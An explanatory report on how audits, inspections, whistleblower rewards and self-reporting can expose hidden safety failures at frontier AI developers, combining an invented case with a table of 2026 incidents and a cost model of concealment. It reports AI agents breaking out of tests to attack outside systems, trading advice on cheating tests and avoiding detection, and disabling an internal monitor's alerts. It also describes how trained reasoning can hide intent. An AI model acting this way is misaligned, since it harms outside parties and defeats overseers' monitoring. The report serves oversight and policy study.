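# Audits, inspections and whistleblower rewards as ways to uncover hidden AI safety failures

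## What is a hidden AI safety failure, and who could reveal it?

The few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models are usually called frontier developers, though each law sets its own threshold of computing power or revenue for who counts. These companies test their models before release, monitor them in use, and publish some of what they find. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), most information about developers' practices comes from the developers themselves, whether by choice, by industry custom or under a legal duty, and employees supply it only in exceptional circumstances.

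A hidden safety failure is a dangerous model behaviour, a failed safeguard, an incident or a broken safety commitment that the regulator and the public do not know about. The developer will often be the first to know about a problem with its own model, and it can lose time and money by admitting it. Audits, inspections and payments to employees who report can all reveal such failures. How much each can reveal depends on what has gone wrong and who already knows.

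### What counts as a failure

Tests can reveal dangerous behaviour before it hurts anyone. In September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model engaged in unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks reach a target by tampering with software or services that the target relies on.

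A safeguard can fail without any visible misbehaviour. Many models reason in writing before they answer, and overseers can read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model intends to misbehave. The check loses its value if training also grades the reasoning, because a model may then learn to write innocent-looking reasoning regardless of what it then does. A technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the part of training that assigns rewards. The same error affected two other Anthropic models, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which draws on Anthropic's own disclosures.

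Some failures affect people outside the company. In 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their testing environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The New York Times describes the attack in an article that also ran in DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*.

A broken safety commitment can be harder to establish than any of these. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity capability under its own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. The accompanying safety document, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, refers to "activating the associated safeguards", but the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had left out safeguards the framework required against a model that deceives its overseers or hides its abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group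 had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The breach remains an allegation, and an auditor asked to settle it would first have to decide what OpenAI had promised.

### Four ways a failure can stay hidden

Suppose a frontier developer called Larch is about to release a model. Larch has promised in its safety rules that the model will comply with no more than 2% of requests for help breaking into industrial control systems. The safety team runs twelve sets of 200 such requests. The model meets the limit in eleven sets. In the twelfth, testers spread each request over a long conversation, and the model complies with 31 of the 200, or 15.5%. Larch then publishes a safety report that contains no false statements but omits the twelfth set. It lists the other eleven and states that the model met the limit in each.

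The weakness in the model could have escaped the public in other ways too, and the remedy changes with each.

If nobody at Larch had thought of trying long conversations, the weakness would still exist, but Larch would have nothing to confess and its staff nothing to report. Penalties for lying and rewards for speaking would therefore not reveal it. Finding it would take more searching, preferably by people with different ideas about where to look. Nobody noticed the Anthropic training error for a long time either. Redwood Research estimates that checking 100 random samples of what the reward system received would probably have caught it, provided that the checker knew what to look for. If 8% of samples are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones include at least one faulty sample is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. An earlier Anthropic error of the same type affected fewer than 0.01% of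 samples, so the same check would have had less than a 1% chance of catching it. Finding such rare faults requires guessing where they are, and Redwood Research suggests concentrating on the parts of training that most influence the finished model.

If the team lead cancels the twelfth set because she is afraid of the result, that is deliberate ignorance, which means choosing not to test or record so that there is nothing to disclose. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe the pressure behind it. Developers pursue capability, speed and market position while also judging whether their own systems are safe enough to release, and safety teams can come under pressure to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. Requiring Larch to publish every result would not prevent this, and might make it more common, because each new test could produce a result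 that is damaging to disclose. The remedy has to act earlier, through a duty to run certain tests and keep the records, or through an outsider who picks the tests. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria. Deliberate ignorance is still difficult to prove, because from outside, a test cancelled out of fear looks the same as one nobody thought of. The only evidence of the difference may be a calendar entry or a colleague who remembers the conversation.

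Alternatively, the two engineers who ran the twelfth set may keep the result to themselves. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses why employees censor themselves in this way. If everyone on the staff gains financially from a release or a rise in the company's market value, an employee who raises a problem puts her colleagues' money at risk as well as her own. She may also worry that talking to an outside reviewer would breach her confidentiality agreement. Larch's managers are hiding nothing in this version and may well want to know, so threatening to punish them for dishonesty achieves little. Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews and a plain statement of what the confidentiality agreements allow. These measures are cheap and suit the problem, but they stop working if the managers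 would rather not hear, and the case then becomes one of deliberate ignorance higher up.

Finally, suppose that the engineers tell their lead, the lead tells a vice-president, and the vice-president strikes the twelfth set from the report. This is concealment, which means that the developer knowingly withholds or misstates a failure. More testing would not help, because Larch already has the result, and better internal channels would not help, because they lead to the person who made the decision. The New York Times described a similar situation at OpenAI. Two employees emailed executives that nobody was monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible to keep releases on schedule, and according to the employees no extra security measures followed. OpenAI's spokesman said that the company takes all such concerns seriously.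 Those executives disregarded a warning, which is less serious than suppressing a result, but in both situations an employee who has already told management can only turn to outsiders.

The remaining way to discourage concealment is to change what the vice-president expects to happen. Whether hiding a failure is worthwhile depends on the detection probability (the chance that a concealed failure comes out by any route), the penalty, and what Larch would lose by owning up. Knowledge of the twelfth set can leave Larch in three ways: an outsider checks, an employee tells someone, or Larch reports it.

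### Evaluations, audits and inspections

People often use these words interchangeably, but they refer to different activities, and each would turn up something different at Larch.

A model evaluation measures what a model does. AISI, for example, tests cyber skills on realistic simulated networks, where an AI agent has to complete a task such as finding a protected piece of data. Either the developer or an outsider can run evaluations. An outside evaluator with access to Larch's model might try long conversations and see the model comply. She would have found the failure but not the concealment, because the model's answers don't show whether Larch had seen the same behavior a month earlier.

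In an audit, someone outside the developer checks whether its safety claims are true and whether it has met its safety duties. An audit may include evaluations, but it also covers records, decisions and staff. Brundage and colleagues argue that testing models in isolation cannot verify every safety claim, because risk also comes from a company's hardware and governance. An auditor at Larch could compare the published report with the log of test runs without testing the model herself, count twelve sets where the report lists eleven, and ask about the difference. But if Larch gives her only the eleven results, she can confirm all of them and sign an accurate statement that misses the failure. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, by how much the auditor has to rely on the company's word. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception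 only at the highest.

Most audits happen once or at intervals. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the developer with continuing access, and so might have been present when the vice-president edited the report.

Government inspections are distinctive because they are compulsory. An inspection right is a power, in law or in a contract, to enter, see documents, question staff or test models. When a government holds that power by statute, the company cannot bargain over the terms or decline to renew the engagement. OSHA, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, inspects workplaces. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that aviation regulators can inspect new aircraft technology in depth and that financial regulators have privileged access to new products. An inspector with comparable powers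 could demand earlier drafts of Larch's report and question the vice-president about the missing row. A government body does not have such powers merely by being official. The same paper records that some developers promised the UK government early or priority access to their models, but a promise is a weaker basis for access than a statute.

### An employee's report

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger, either within the company or to outsiders. Workers can know about systems that the public cannot test. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to describe models that the two companies had not released.

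One of Larch's engineers still has the draft with twelve rows. She can give a regulator the date, the file and the name of the person who removed the row, which an auditor might spend weeks searching for. But Larch could fire her or sue her over a confidentiality agreement. Reporting anonymously would protect her only a little, since just four people knew the result.

Anti-retaliation protection is a rule against punishing a worker for reporting. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a worker who suffers retaliation can usually sue the employer or complain to an agency, often OSHA, and may win compensation or get the job back. She receives no money for the report itself, so at best she ends up, after a legal fight, roughly where she would have been had she kept quiet.

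A reward scheme pays for the report, usually with a share of the penalty that the authority collects. The Institute for Law and AI notes that only a few of the US statutes that protect whistleblowers also offer substantial money. Money can make up for losses that no court order repairs, such as being known to other employers as a troublemaker. But if leaving out the twelfth set breaks no rule that carries a fine, there is no penalty to share and the engineer receives nothing, however dangerous the model is. Protection can have a similar gap, because some laws cover only reports of law-breaking, while others extend to any substantial danger to the public.

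Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, conclude that a programme should offer rewards, protection, anonymous reporting and advice for people still deciding whether to report, and should have enough staff to handle the reports it receives. They studied 30 whistleblowers in 15 industries, in cases from 1978 to 2020. Because all of them came forward, the cases are better evidence of what whistleblowers go through than of how many silent employees a payment would have persuaded to report.

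### The developer's own report

Self-reporting means the developer itself tells an authority about a failure. Kolt and colleagues suggest that such reports could include the results of internal and external safety tests, incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and cases where a company's procedures failed or staff did not follow them. The twelfth set belongs on that list. Self-reporting could yield the most for the least effort of the three routes, because Larch has the logs, knows how its testers got the model to comply, and can start a repair the same day.

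Larch also has the most control over this route. Unless a law dictates otherwise, the company decides whether to report, when, and in what words. Published reports have the same problem. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Claude Mythos Preview, and judged that they posed no significant safety risk for a model at that level of capability. It removed some passages from the public version because of misuse risk and commercial sensitivity, and promised to show them to some outside reviewers, who would comment on whether the cuts were appropriate. This disclosure is useful, but a reader of the public version cannot tell whether the list of errors is complete. Brundage and colleagues observe that people can rarely tell from public information whether a developer has softened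 or withheld a bad finding. Larch's report on eleven sets would look the same as an honest report from a company that had run only eleven. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that developers have reasons to disclose selectively in the documents they publish with their models, and proposes outside audits as one complement.

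The routes also affect each other. As an invented example, suppose an auditor has a 0.3 probability of finding the missing set, and there is a 0.2 probability that one of the engineers would report it. The detection probability would be 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 0.44, if the two were independent, but they probably are not. An auditor who interviews the engineers in private gives them a chance to speak without seeking out a regulator, and an inspector can learn from an engineer's tip which log to open. A vice-president who expects either of these to happen has less to gain from striking out the row, and may decide to report the result while she still has the choice.

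## How have failures at AI developers come to light so far?

Larch is invented, but the incidents in this table are real, and all of them happened or became public in 2026. Most involve AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In most cases, an agent got into someone else's website or system while its developer was testing or training it.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who told whom | Delay |
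|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: an early Claude Opus 4.6 reaches outside systems | January | August | Anthropic told those affected, and told the public on 9 September | About seven months to notice, then 9 to 39 days to tell the public |
| Anthropic: three models reach three organisations | From April | Late July | Anthropic told the organisations, and told the public on 30 July | Up to four months to notice, then nine days at most |
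| OpenAI: agents take over a German wiki | From May | Between June and August, by other people's accounts | Researchers told Reuters, which published on 4 September; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | About four months in all |
| Google: Gemini reaches three companies | May | Unclear | Google confirmed it in September, after a press report | About four months in all |
| OpenAI: an agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September; the government told the public on 24 September | Up to 54 days to notice, then at least 29 to tell the agency |
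| OpenAI: agents attack Hugging Face | July | By 21 July | Hugging Face told the public on 16 July; OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July | Five days between the two announcements |
| Meta: a breach linked to testing | Unclear | Unclear | Meta disclosed it in August | Unclear |
| OpenAI: agents weaken an internal monitoring system, twice | 3 and 6 October | The same days | OpenAI told the public on 20 October | 17 and 14 days |

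Each delay includes the time the developer took to notice the failure and the time it then took to tell anyone. A developer can lengthen the first by choosing not to look for failures, and the second by concealing those it has found.

### Failures that developers noticed late

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, came to light because the company noticed it. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent had got into part of the company's systems. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agent it was. According to TechCentral's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*, co-founder Clement Delangue later said the company had suspected a frontier developer because the agent was so sophisticated.

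OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity, according to the company's statement of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), but it took a while to connect this to the activity at Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials, heard that Hugging Face had already done so, and only then learned that its own models were responsible. Some of the five days between the announcements were spent working out what had happened, so the delay is weak evidence of secrecy.

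The behaviour that led to the Hugging Face intrusion had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on the company's own technical report. At one point the agents' activity knocked out an internal system. Researchers investigated, fixed the immediate weakness and resumed the tests, and OpenAI later admitted that they had not understood the wider significance of what they had found, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026). A duty to report known failures would probably not have helped at that stage, because the staff thought they had dealt with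 a technical fault.

Anthropic found its first three incidents after OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident prompted it to review more than 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. The review showed that three models had reached the systems of three real organisations. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that two of the organisations had not noticed. Anthropic announced the incidents at most nine days after starting the review, which is quick. But the oldest dated from April, and it isn't clear when Anthropic would have looked if OpenAI had not had a worse incident.

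The review also missed a January incident, which Anthropic found in August and disclosed on 9 September, according to The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing*. Anthropic said it had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that staff found the missing set while gathering transcripts for METR, a research organisation Anthropic had engaged to investigate. Preparing for an outside inquiry therefore exposed a failure before the inquiry itself had found anything.

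OpenAI noticed the October incidents much faster. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that agents working on two internal coding tasks weakened a system that flags misbehaving models and turned off its alerts. The company listed no outside party as affected and said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. It detected both incidents on the day they happened, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026), and published them about two weeks later. An outsider would have had little chance of finding either incident, because there was no victim to complain and no trace on the public internet.

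### Failures that developers disclosed late

The best-documented case is the breach of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. In November 2026 the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) turned them into a timeline. An internal OpenAI agent got into the portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. At 2.42am on 10 September the company emailed the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

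The agency's staff read the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The public heard on 24 September, 97 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to send the email, and the last 14 passed after the Australian government received it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay. He also said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

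The 29-day delay may have an innocent explanation. A review of billions of runs turns up many suspicious events, and OpenAI told ITPro that it was handling them in order of severity and type of impact on outsiders. By that standard, though, a break-in at a government health website should have been among the first it handled. Sending the warning to a general tip-off address did not speed things up either.

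OpenAI took longer to acknowledge its agents' activity on DseWiki, a German-language website for programmers that anyone can edit. *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter for Reuters, first reported the activity on 4 September, though it had begun in May. Outside researchers searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents had found more than 15,000 edits in late August, in which agents swapped advice on cheating in tests and avoiding detection. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and had kept it quiet while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. The researchers suspect that OpenAI knew earlier. According to The Indian Express, internet addresses associated with OpenAI visited the site in June, and the agents' posts fell sharply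 afterwards.

OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. It said that it had regarded the wiki episode as another instance of misalignment, the industry's term for a model doing something its developers did not intend, and that it had already published similar instances. The company added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges agents' misuse of German wiki*, 2026). This is partly fair, since developers have long written up odd model behaviour as research, with no deadline and no list of people to notify. But OpenAI did not need an industry standard to write to the wiki's owner, who was deleting the agents' pages by hand in June. On 16 September the company published its own voluntary standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months.

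Google's and Meta's delays in disclosure are harder to judge because it is unclear when each company noticed its incident. Google's Gemini reached the systems of three companies during tests in May, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, which counts Google as at least the fourth large developer to acknowledge such an incident in 2026. Google kept quiet for about four months if it noticed in May, longer than OpenAI did over Medicare, but hardly delayed at all if it noticed in September. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents at all three developers involved the same testing company. When one client of a shared vendor finds a problem, the other clients have a reason to check their own tests.

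### What employees have revealed

Employees have rarely been the first to make an incident public, and for years OpenAI's contracts discouraged them from speaking out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned from the company in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

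Vox published the terms in May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former staff from the promise. Until then, outsiders could have learned very little from former employees' silence, because those with nothing to report and those who had signed to keep their shares would both have stayed quiet.

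In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection is not enough because it covers mainly illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked the companies to end agreements that bar criticism over risks, to create an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, to foster a culture that tolerates open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

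The following month the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any whistleblower payment. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. Both the letter and the complaint were about obstacles to exposing dangerous models, and neither exposed a particular one.

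A 2026 dispute shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell why an employee was fired. In January OpenAI fired the vice-president who led its product policy team. According to the Wall Street Journal, she had opposed a plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. OpenAI told her that she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, and said publicly that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation absolutely false. Both accounts fit the known sequence of events. Her former colleagues may not know which is right either, and those who suspect retaliation have a reason to keep their own objections to themselves.

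NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in September 2026 before his shares had vested and warned that AI could kill all humans. He gave up money to leave, which makes it more likely that he meant it. But an inspector could not tell from such a general warning what to investigate.

The employees who spoke to Axios in November about unreleased models had even more direct access to the evidence. Some wanted new training to stop, and some feared their leaders would put profit ahead of safety, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The employees stayed anonymous, which protects them but makes their claims harder to check.

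### Does any case prove concealment?

In most of the incidents, nobody at the developer noticed the failure at first. This was true of all four Anthropic incidents and of the Medicare breach, which nobody at the developer noticed until August. It was also true of the Hugging Face attack, although OpenAI had seen warning signs and misread them.

No case clearly shows deliberate ignorance. The closest is an allegation about the wider pattern of agent activity that included the wiki. Four people told Seetharaman and Satter that some investigators at OpenAI wanted to look more closely but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI said claims that its legal team discouraged investigation were false. If the four are right, the company avoided finding out how far the problem went. But managers also turn down investigations because they are expensive or because staff are busy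 with an emergency, and OpenAI had an emergency in August.

OpenAI's exit agreements are the closest example to the case in which employees keep what they know from managers who would want to hear it. The match is imperfect because the company itself wrote the agreements. They gave staff a strong financial reason to stay silent, but they aren't evidence that anyone was hiding a particular failure.

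The wiki incident is the strongest candidate for a case of concealment. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026). In confirming the incident, OpenAI did not say when it had learned of it. Pat Ryan, a member of the US Congress, said that he and a colleague had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer.

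This evidence is suggestive, but it isn't proof. The sources are anonymous, and refusing to answer is different from answering falsely. OpenAI's public statements don't settle the matter either. In a 28 July update, OpenAI said it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. That could have been true even if the company already knew about the wiki, just as Larch's report on eleven sets of tests contained no false sentence.

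The European Commission could clear up part of this by saying when it received OpenAI's incident report about the wiki. Nolan notes that it confirmed to reporters that it had received the report but would not give the date. If the report arrived before 4 September, a regulator already knew, and OpenAI had withheld the incident only from the public. If it arrived afterwards, the evidence that OpenAI concealed the incident is stronger. A dated message in which someone with authority over disclosure learns of the incident and decides to say nothing would be better evidence still.

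The Medicare papers come closer to that standard on one point, because they establish that OpenAI knew by 12 August. They show a delay of at least 29 days but no decision to withhold the information, and the company eventually wrote to the agency without a journalist forcing it to. The present evidence proves late disclosure in the Medicare case, but it does not prove concealment in any of the incidents, including the wiki case, where concealment is alleged.

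### Why the record cannot show how much stays hidden

The table does not show that concealment is rare, because a successfully concealed failure would not appear in it. Suppose the public knows of ten incidents. If each incident had an 80% chance of becoming public, the true total would be about 12 or 13. If the chance were 8%, the total would be about 125. The public would see the same ten incidents in both cases, so nobody can estimate the chance of detection or the true total from the public record alone.

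The known cases are also unrepresentative. Nearly all of them affected someone outside the developer, which gave a victim or a researcher something to find. Even then, the victims often noticed nothing, as with the Australian government and two of the three organisations in the Anthropic case. A failed internal safeguard or a suppressed test result, like Larch's twelfth set, is much less likely to come to light, and such failures would be the easiest to conceal.

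The table also reflects how much people searched for failures. Most of its cases became public within about two months of the Hugging Face attack, which prompted much of the searching. Anthropic reviewed its transcripts, OpenAI reviewed its past runs, and outsiders searched the web. Three days after the wiki story, one researcher had counted 18 more sites that OpenAI's agents had used and the company had not disclosed, and he told Reuters that there was almost certainly more. The table can't be used to rank the developers, because OpenAI could have the most rows either because it had the most failures or because more people looked for them.

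*Scoop: Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were working through tens of thousands of incidents in late September. Some of these may be as serious as the Medicare breach, but many could be trivial or false alarms, so the total is a poor measure of serious failures. It mainly reflects how many incidents the developers still had to review, and how much depended on their judgement of what was worth publishing.

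Recent months also look better than they should, because failures can take months to become public. Anthropic's January incident did not become public until September. An October 2026 incident with the same delay would emerge in June 2027. OpenAI's same-day detection in October may reflect better monitoring, but the record for that month can so far include only failures that somebody found and disclosed quickly.

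Two independent searches would give a better estimate of the number of incidents than any single list. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose that a developer's private review finds 40 incidents on outside websites, researchers separately find 20, and 10 are on both lists. The researchers have found a quarter of the developer's incidents. If they also found a quarter of all incidents, the total is about 80, including 30 on neither list. The true number would probably be higher, because both groups would tend to find the most noticeable incidents and miss the same quiet ones. The developer would also have to share its full list, and the estimate would not include failures that leave no trace outside the company.

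## When does it pay a developer to hide a failure?

Economists usually treat breaking a rule as a gamble. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and effort on something else. A higher chance of conviction or a heavier punishment makes the offence less attractive. Becker meant the analysis to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery, and it also applies to a company deciding whether to hide a bad test result.

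Suppose that Larch's vice-president, with the result of the twelfth set in front of her, weighs only the company's money. If she discloses the result, Larch loses D, the cost of delay, repair and lost sales, and it may also pay R, a penalty for the failure it has reported. If she hides the result, Larch pays a larger penalty, F, but only if the failure comes out, which has probability q. Hiding therefore costs q × F on average, and Larch hides the failure when

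q × F < D + R

To make disclosure pay, F has to exceed (D + R) / q. Lawsuits and lost customers count towards F as well as fines.

The condition assumes that concealment saves D permanently. This holds for a delay, since Larch keeps the revenue from having launched three months earlier. It holds less well for a repair, which Larch may have to make anyway once the failure comes out. If Larch had to bear all of D upon exposure, it would hide the failure only when q × (F + D) < D + R, and a smaller penalty would deter it.

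For a developer that is indifferent to risk, only the product of q and F matters. A 10% chance of losing $500 million deters as much as a 50% chance of losing $100 million. Auditors cost money and writing a larger fine into law costs almost nothing, so the cheapest policy appears to be rare checks backed by enormous fines. Becker's model gives the same result for offenders who are indifferent to risk. If offenders enjoy risk, raising the chance of conviction deters them more than raising the punishment by the same percentage. If they dislike risk, the reverse is true. A developer that is gambling on winning a race might be one that enjoys risk, though that is a guess.

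Fines are also limited in size. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) assumes that no fine can exceed what the offender owns, and laws usually set a much lower cap. If the cap is below D, disclosure would not pay even if detection were certain, unless losses from lawsuits and departing customers made up the difference.

### The chance that a hidden failure comes out

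An audit might find the failure, or an employee might report it. Let a be the chance that an audit finds it, n the number of employees who know about it, and w the chance that any one of them reports it. The failure stays hidden only if the audit misses it, with probability 1 − a, and all n employees keep quiet, with probability (1 − w)ⁿ. If these events are independent,

q = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − w)ⁿ

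Suppose the audit has a 0.2 chance of finding the failure (a), and each of 20 employees (n) has a 0.02 chance of reporting it (w). The chance that no employee reports it is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. Multiplying by the 0.8 chance that the audit misses the failure gives about 0.53, so q is about 0.47. The employees therefore more than double the chance of discovery, from 0.2 with the audit alone to about 0.47.

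When D is $50 million and R is zero, disclosure pays only if F exceeds about $107 million. The table changes one input at a time.

| Case | q | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.47 | $107 million |
| The audit is twice as likely to find the failure (a = 0.4) | 0.60 | $83 million |
| Each employee is twice as likely to report it (w = 0.04) | 0.65 | $77 million |
| Only five employees know (n = 5) | 0.28 | $181 million |
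| No audit (a = 0) | 0.33 | $150 million |
| No employee ever reports (w = 0) | 0.20 | $250 million |

These numbers are illustrative because the public record of AI incidents is too thin to supply real ones. The direction of each change is more reliable than its size, and whether audits or employees matter more depends on the inputs. Doubling w has a larger effect than doubling a in the table only because so many people know about the failure. With 13 or fewer informed employees, doubling a has the larger effect, so audits matter most when the fewest people know. At Larch, three people besides the vice-president know about the twelfth set, which puts q at about 0.25. Doubling the audit's chance would raise q to 0.44, while doubling each employee's chance would raise it only to 0.29.

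The chance a depends on how often auditors examine a model and how often they find a hidden failure when it has one. Kaplow and Shavell allow for examiners who sometimes miss a violation, and multiply the two probabilities. If auditors examine half of Larch's models and find 40% of the hidden failures in those models, a is 0.2. Auditing every model would double a, and so would giving the auditors enough access to find 80% of the failures.

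The formula's most doubtful assumption is that employees decide independently whether to report. Colleagues tend to have the same reasons for keeping quiet, such as their shares and confidentiality agreements. If nobody ever reports at nine developers out of ten, and each employee at the tenth has a 0.2 chance of reporting, the average chance that an employee reports, w, is still 0.02. But the average chance of exposure, q, falls from 0.47 to 0.28, the same as if only five people at each developer knew and each decided independently. It falls because one report is enough to expose a failure, so further reports at the same developer add nothing. In the extreme case, where either all twenty employees report or none does, q is 0.22, the same as if only one employee knew.

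Correlated silence also changes which remedies work. In the example with one outspoken workforce in ten, doubling each employee's chance of reporting at the outspoken developer doubles the average w but leaves q at 0.28, because somebody there would almost certainly have spoken anyway. Making a second developer's workforce as outspoken as the first also doubles the average w, but raises q to 0.36. This is a reason to remove whatever silences a whole workforce, such as the exit agreements OpenAI used until 2024, rather than further encourage people who already feel free to talk.

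### Paying for secrecy

Larch can also spend money to lower q. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) studies offenders who can do this and concludes that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one. A heavier fine gives offenders more reason to spend money on avoiding it, and society gets nothing for that spending.

The simplest precaution for a frontier developer is to tell fewer people. Suppose Larch can limit the result to five employees instead of twenty, which lowers q from 0.47 to 0.28. If F is $60 million, Larch would have hidden the failure anyway, and the restriction cuts its expected penalty by about $11 million. If F is $100 million, the saving is about $19 million. Larch will pay up to that much for secrecy, so in this range a higher fine makes it willing to spend more on secrecy but no more likely to disclose the failure.

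A $120 million fine is high enough if twenty employees know about the failure, because hiding it then costs Larch $56 million on average, while disclosing it costs $50 million. But hiding it costs only $33 million if five employees know, so Larch will still hide the failure if it can restrict the information for less than $17 million. The restriction is worth nothing to Larch only once the fine reaches about $181 million. A regulator that calculated the fine from the number of people who know today would set it too low. Restricting the information could also make the model less safe, since the people Larch doesn't tell may include those best able to repair it.

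Heyes (1994), in *Endogenous Inspectability*, describes a more elaborate precaution. A polluting firm might set up "sanitised areas", harmless parts of the plant that exist only to occupy inspectors. Suppose an inspector has time to check five outlets, chosen at random, at a plant with twenty legal outlets and one illegal one. Her chance of finding the illegal outlet is 24%, but it falls to 12% if the firm adds twenty dummies. Larch could similarly bury the twelfth set among hundreds of routine test runs, provided that the auditor picks runs at random and nobody tells her where to look.

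Surprise inspections plausibly work against a firm that would tidy up before an announced visit. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* describes the intuition that they work well against firms that can prepare, because they catch the firm off guard. They are less likely to work against precautions that Larch takes on the day it gets the result, such as keeping the list of recipients short, because the visit comes too late to prevent them.

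### A lower penalty for owning up

The right-hand side of the condition includes R, the penalty for a self-reported failure. With q at 0.47, each extra dollar of R raises the F needed by about $2.15. If Larch expects a $10 million fine for an honest report, the penalty for concealment has to be about $129 million instead of $107 million.

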